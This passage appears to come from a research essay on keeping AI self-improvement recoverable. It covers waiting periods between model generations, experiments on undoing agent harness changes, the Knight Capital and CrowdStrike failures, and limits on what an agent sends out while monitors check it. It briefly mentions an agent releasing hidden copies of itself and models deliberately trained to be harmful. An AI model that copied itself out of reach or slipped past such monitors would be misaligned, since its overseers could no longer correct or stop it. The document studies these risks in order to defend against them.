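In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that US law should limit how fast AI improves AI. A company that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

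BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 days to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals. Anthropic has separately delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls that delay very substantial because the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

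Amodei mainly wants to stop the cycle of AI improving AI from accelerating out of control, but critics doubt that the wait would slow it much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. There, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect was small because researchers could carry on with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude would reach a critical level of capability in six more generations, in which case 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years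 of slower progress, and probably international agreement.

Gould and Bostock's result is more encouraging for detecting faults. If their model is right, each new generation could be tested for 60 days before it influenced its successor, with a total delay of about four months. The seven changes at OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough idea of how long such a test period should be. On the companies' own services, each change took between 4 and 34 days to reverse, and at least three took more than 14 days.

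However, those faults were discovered while huge numbers of people were using the models. A hundred testers each making 100 requests a day would make 600,000 requests in 60 days. A service with a million requests a day passes that total in under 15 hours. Automated tests could make as many requests, but they would cover only problems somebody had thought to test for. A wait is therefore more useful if the public can already use the model, although a dangerous model could do harm during that time.

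annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule under which a company could use a new model only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait might start at 10 days and increase to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to appear, for instance when many copies work together, when a task lasts a long time, or when the model builds up memories. The company would give an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, at the start of the wait. The auditor could then confirm that the model the company tested was the one it went on to use.

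This would prevent one kind of mismatch between tests and real use, but a fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the software around them. All six of Anthropic's faults were in code, settings or instructions, so the fingerprint would not have changed. An auditor would also need fingerprints of the harness and of the software that runs the model, and the wait would have to restart whenever an important part of either changed.

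## When the earlier state cannot be restored

A waiting period gives people time to find a fault in a new version, but finding it helps only if they can still go back to the old one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions that must all hold for an earlier state to be restored exactly: somebody recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the change can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside the system has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

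Waghmare and Sufi studied actions that AI agents take through tools, such as editing files, but a self-modification can fail the same conditions. The record may leave out something the change overwrote. The change may have broken the mechanism that restores the record, or the old version may no longer be safe to run. The changed system may also have already sent messages or money that no checkpoint can bring back.

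### What an undo program needs to know

In the main experiment of *EvoUndo*, a language model proposed changes, such as adding a tool, to an agent's harness for 600 tasks. With each change, the model supplied one program to record part of the old state and another to undo the change using that record. To pass the recovery test, an undo program had to work from many starting states, because one that works in the state it was written for may fail in another. Of the 478 changes that improved the harness, 197 (41%) failed this test.

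Suppose a change raises a timeout, the number of seconds the agent waits for a reply, from 30 to 60. Afterwards the harness contains the number 60 and no trace of 30. It would look exactly the same if the timeout had been 45 before, so no program can work out from the new state alone which number to restore. If s is the old state, m the change, w(s) a record of the relevant part of s, and u the undo program, recovery requires:

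u(m(s), w(s)) = s

Before changing a setting, the agent has to record whether the setting exists and, if it does, its current value. If the setting didn't exist before the change, the undo program has to delete it instead of writing a value. The undo program also needs some information that exists only after the change, such as the identifier the computer gives a new network connection, so the software saves a receipt as well.

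Lists are harder to restore than single values. Suppose the harness passes every request through an ordered list of filters, and a change inserts a new first filter, a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests can pass. The instruction "delete the first filter" undoes this only if nothing else has changed. If someone has since put a security filter in front, the instruction deletes that and leaves the rate limiter. "Delete the rate limiter" could also fail if the list already had another one further down. The undo program needs a record of what was in the list before the change, and in what order.

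The 100 tasks about settings produced 96 changes that passed the recovery test and no improvements that failed it. The 100 tasks about the list of filters produced one change that passed and 75 improvements that failed. The model had to write its programs in a language that could record and restore settings, prompts, tools and routing rules, but that had no instruction for restoring an ordered list.

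In standard repair, the model received a report of the failure and had up to four attempts to correct its programs. It fixed none of the 197 cases. A reference program with access to the test states could write a working undo for 48 of them in the original language, and for 191 in a richer language that also covered ordered lists, files, network connections and event listeners (code that runs when a particular event happens). The model fixed 180 with the richer language. In the original language, it fixed 38 of the 48 once the failure reports listed exactly which parts of the state had not been restored.

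Most of these changes were therefore reversible in principle, but the agent lacked the means to reverse them. Designers need to add the richer language before something goes wrong, because part of what it adds is the ability to record more of the old state in advance. The model's ability also matters. On a sample of 48 failures that needed the richer language, the original model fixed 47 and a smaller model fixed 18.

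A complete copy of the harness contains everything needed to undo a change, but restoring it also removes every good change made since the copy was taken. The researchers tested this on 300 more tasks by making a second, legitimate change after the first and then trying to undo only the first.

| Method | Success when the second change affected a different part | Success when it affected the same part |
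|---|---|---|
| Restore a complete copy | 0% | 0% |
| Restore a copy of only the affected parts | 100% | 53% |
| Run the model's undo program | 81% | 44% |

Simple copies of the affected parts did better than the programs the model wrote, so they are the better choice where the software can save and restore those parts directly. Restoring the complete copy scored zero because it also erased the later change, which the test counted as a failure. After a seriously harmful change, losing some later work may be acceptable.

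Restoring an earlier state can also erase someone else's later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added an edit on behalf of another person, and then restored the original file, which erased the other person's edit. A program that merged the two versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a similar test, deleting a table that an agent had created made a database look as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had since added. *DART* (2026) makes the general point that a rollback can be mechanically possible but invalid because of what others have come to depend on.

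### A return to code that no longer worked

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update led it to trade hundreds of millions of shares by mistake, and it lost more than $460 million. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, traced the fault to an old function called Power Peg.

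Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones, sent them to the market and counted the shares traded until the order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight had spread the installation over several days, but the code was not used until a new trading programme opened on 1 August, so the gradual release did not reveal the mistake.

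When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough. Knight's staff looked for the cause while trading continued. In one attempt to stop the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

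Removing the newest change is a natural first response, and the success-story algorithm works this way. At Knight, removing the new code brought back the old code but not the conditions in which it had been harmless. The fault in Power Peg, like the wrong thruster settings on the Hitomi satellite, had no effect until something activated it. A self-modifying agent could make the same mistake by restoring its old code after other programs have started sending it data in a new format, or after the new version has stored memories that the old one misreads.

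A simple check could have caught the fault without anyone understanding it. Knight had no adequate control that compared the orders leaving the server with those coming in, which is the sort of balance a parity equation tests. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

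The SEC also found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would have stopped the orders regardless of the cause, but Knight tried to find the cause first, while losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

### A fix that crashed machines could not download

The security company CrowdStrike's main program, Falcon, starts early when Windows boots so that it can catch malicious software, and it regularly downloads files that describe new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows crash. Engineers quickly found the faulty file and withdrew it.

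CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file could contain criteria for 21 values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. The new file set a specific criterion for that value, and the program tried to read a value that wasn't there. The software that checked files before release had missed the problem because it was written as if the program would supply all 21 values.

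CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of computers it had reached by then at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to detect the fault, trace it and decide to revert the file. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later. A computer that had already crashed needed to download the corrected file, but the faulty one could crash it again before it connected. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart such computers, preferably on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand, and an encrypted disk might require a recovery key. About 99% of installations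 were back online by 29 July, ten days after CrowdStrike released the faulty file.

The repair was slow because it relied on the machines that the change had broken. Customers who ran Windows on virtual machines in the cloud could recover more easily, either by attaching the virtual disk to a working machine and deleting the file there, or by returning to a snapshot from before 04:09. Similarly, MOSS keeps its supervisor outside the agent's container so that recovery does not rely on an agent that a change may have broken.

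CrowdStrike already released the program's own code in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not do this for the downloaded files, which it classed as configuration data rather than code. It has since added staged releases for them and promised to test rollbacks. Designers of AI agents could easily make a similar mistake by testing an agent's code more carefully than its notes and instructions, which can do just as much harm.

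Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes a Windows 11 feature for computers that repeatedly fail to start. The computer loads a separate recovery system, which connects to the internet and looks for a fix. A test mode lets people rehearse the process with a simulated crash. Microsoft warns that the feature won't always find a fix, and it is off by default on computers that large organisations manage centrally.

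### Effects that have left the system

Restoring a checkpoint changes only the system's own state. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out.

One survey covers programs that recover from a crash by going back to a checkpoint and continuing from there. Recovery is correct if the system's internal state agrees with what the outside world has already seen. Suppose a cash machine pays out £100, and then the bank's computer crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the withdrawal. The customer has the money, but the account shows no withdrawal.

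Preventing this is called the *output commit problem*. Before the system sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output. The bank's computer could save the withdrawal to permanent storage before releasing the cash. This delays each output until the save finishes.

This works for crashes because the output was correct and the recovered system only needs a record of it. After a harmful change, the output itself may be wrong. A saved record of a mistaken payment helps people trace the money but doesn't return it. The equivalent precaution is to hold back each output until somebody has checked the work that produced it. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) describes a system that does this for AI agents. It keeps the agent's local changes reversible and holds back its outside effects until it has checked the whole task.

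A hold stops only the harm that the monitor detects before the hold ends. Suppose an agent sends 50 emails a day and its monitor takes three days to detect a harmful change. Without a hold, 150 emails will have gone out by then. A one-day hold reduces this to 100, and a three-day hold reduces it to none, but many emails are useless if they arrive three days late.

Restoring an agent can also cause new effects, because the agent forgets what it has done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from the state of the world, and restoring a checkpoint usually resets only the beliefs. Servers often guard against repeated requests by checking a reference number, which works if the restored program sends the same request with the same number. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a language-model agent tends to write a new request with a new number instead.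 In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials in which it was restored to a checkpoint just before the payment, and never paid twice in ten trials without a restore.

Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems, such as emails sent twice, in 12 agent frameworks. They proposed keeping a log of irreversible actions that a rollback leaves in place, but had not yet built it. If the restored agent repeats a request, the software would find it in the log and return the original answer without acting again. Designers therefore have to decide which of the agent's records a rollback should reset and which it must keep. Keeping all of the agent's memory would prevent duplicate payments, but it would also preserve any harmful lessons stored there.

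### Compensation

When nobody can reverse an effect, a *compensating transaction* may offset it. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of this idea in AI agents to the *saga*, a method for long database operations that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step in a saga has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, an agent arranging a trip might book a flight, then a hotel, then fail to get the traveller a visa. It would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The traveller would no longer have unwanted bookings but might have to pay a cancellation fee.

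Waghmare and Sufi treat compensation as different from restoration, and warn that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Some of the things an AI agent can release are very hard to compensate for:

| What the agent has released | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A message | A correction or an apology | Whatever the reader learned or did because of it |
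| A payment | A refund | Fees, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |
| Published data | Deleting the original | Copies that other people have made |
| A copy of the agent | Shutting down the copies people can find | Hidden copies and everything they do |
| Training data for a successor | Removing the data and retraining | Models that others have already built from it |

Many of the tools that agents use can make changes that cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115, or 57%, in the least reversible class. These figures come from draft ratings. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, about half stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a less reversible class. Research on recovery is limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey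 of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

Training data has already carried an unwanted habit from one model to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models began mentioning goblins and similar creatures so often. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style while training a "Nerdy" personality, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned such creatures. The habit spread beyond that personality, and OpenAI later found many examples of it in data used to train GPT-5.5.

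According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, in March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality that was causing its models to mention goblins, and the mentions became much rarer in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone noticed the problem, so the withdrawal didn't fix that model, and OpenAI had to add an instruction telling it not to talk about goblins.

This habit was harmless, and engineers could find examples by searching for a word. A tendency to write code with subtle security holes would be harder to find. Retraining may not remove it either, since corrective training only partly repaired the GPT-4.1 models that researchers had deliberately made harmful.

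### Checking the way back before the change

An agent can't record the old timeout after overwriting it, and an administrator can't install a recovery tool on a computer that no longer starts. Before the system makes a change, designers therefore have to establish that they can undo it. This brings back part of what the proof-first view required, a prior check that can block the change.

Designers need to prove a much narrower statement than the Gödel machine's target theorem, which covers all future reward. They need to show that u(m(s), w(s)) = s for every state s in which the system might make the change, and that the undo program will always be able to run. They can show both without proving that the change is good. If the restoring software stays fixed while the agent changes, the proof also doesn't rely on the new agent's reasoning, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle.

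A complete copy stored where the agent can't write may be enough to restore an agent's own files. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) addresses the related problem of how agent software should save its work, stop and resume. It defines the correct behavior in a machine-checked model and tests five agent frameworks against that definition.

*EvoUndo* relies on tests instead, which involve the same trade-off as tests of the changes themselves. On 300 new tasks, each undo program first had to work from two test states. Of the programs that passed, 17% then failed a larger test with 100 states. When the programs had to work from 20 test states, all 105 that passed also passed the larger test, but the number of usable undo programs fell from 149 to 105. By the 3/p rule, 105 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%.

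Waghmare and Sufi's software applies a similar rule to individual actions. If an action is reversible only because of a backup, the software treats it as less reversible unless it has first received confirmation of the backup. It puts unknown tools in the least reversible class, and by default requires a person's approval for any action it doesn't classify as exactly reversible. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Someone who gives an agent a few tasks a day could manage that, but the requests would be too frequent for an agent that works through hundreds. The software doesn't make the backups or check for effects that a tool's description omits.

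The cases at Knight and CrowdStrike suggest what a check of the way back should include:

1. Save everything the change could affect, including settings, memories and the versions of any programs that exchange data with the system.
2. Break a trial copy on purpose, so that it won't start, and restore it from outside.
3. Run the restored version on current inputs, not only on those it handled in the past.
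4. Limit what the new version can send out until the monitor has had time to find a fault.

CrowdStrike's customers would have learned at the second step that they had to repair many of their machines by hand, and Knight would have learned at the third that its old code no longer stopped sending orders when it should.

The fourth step can limit the damage from an outside effect, though it can't make the effect reversible. If a new version may spend at most £200 a day, and people need at most ten days to detect a fault and restore the old version, a bad change can waste no more than £2,000. This limit depends on the delay, so a fault that nobody notices would go on wasting £200 a day. A total budget of £2,000 that only a person can renew prevents this, unless the person renews it without noticing the fault. A single release of a copy of the agent, or of training data for a successor, could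 do lasting harm, so the limit on such releases has to be zero until people have reviewed the new version.
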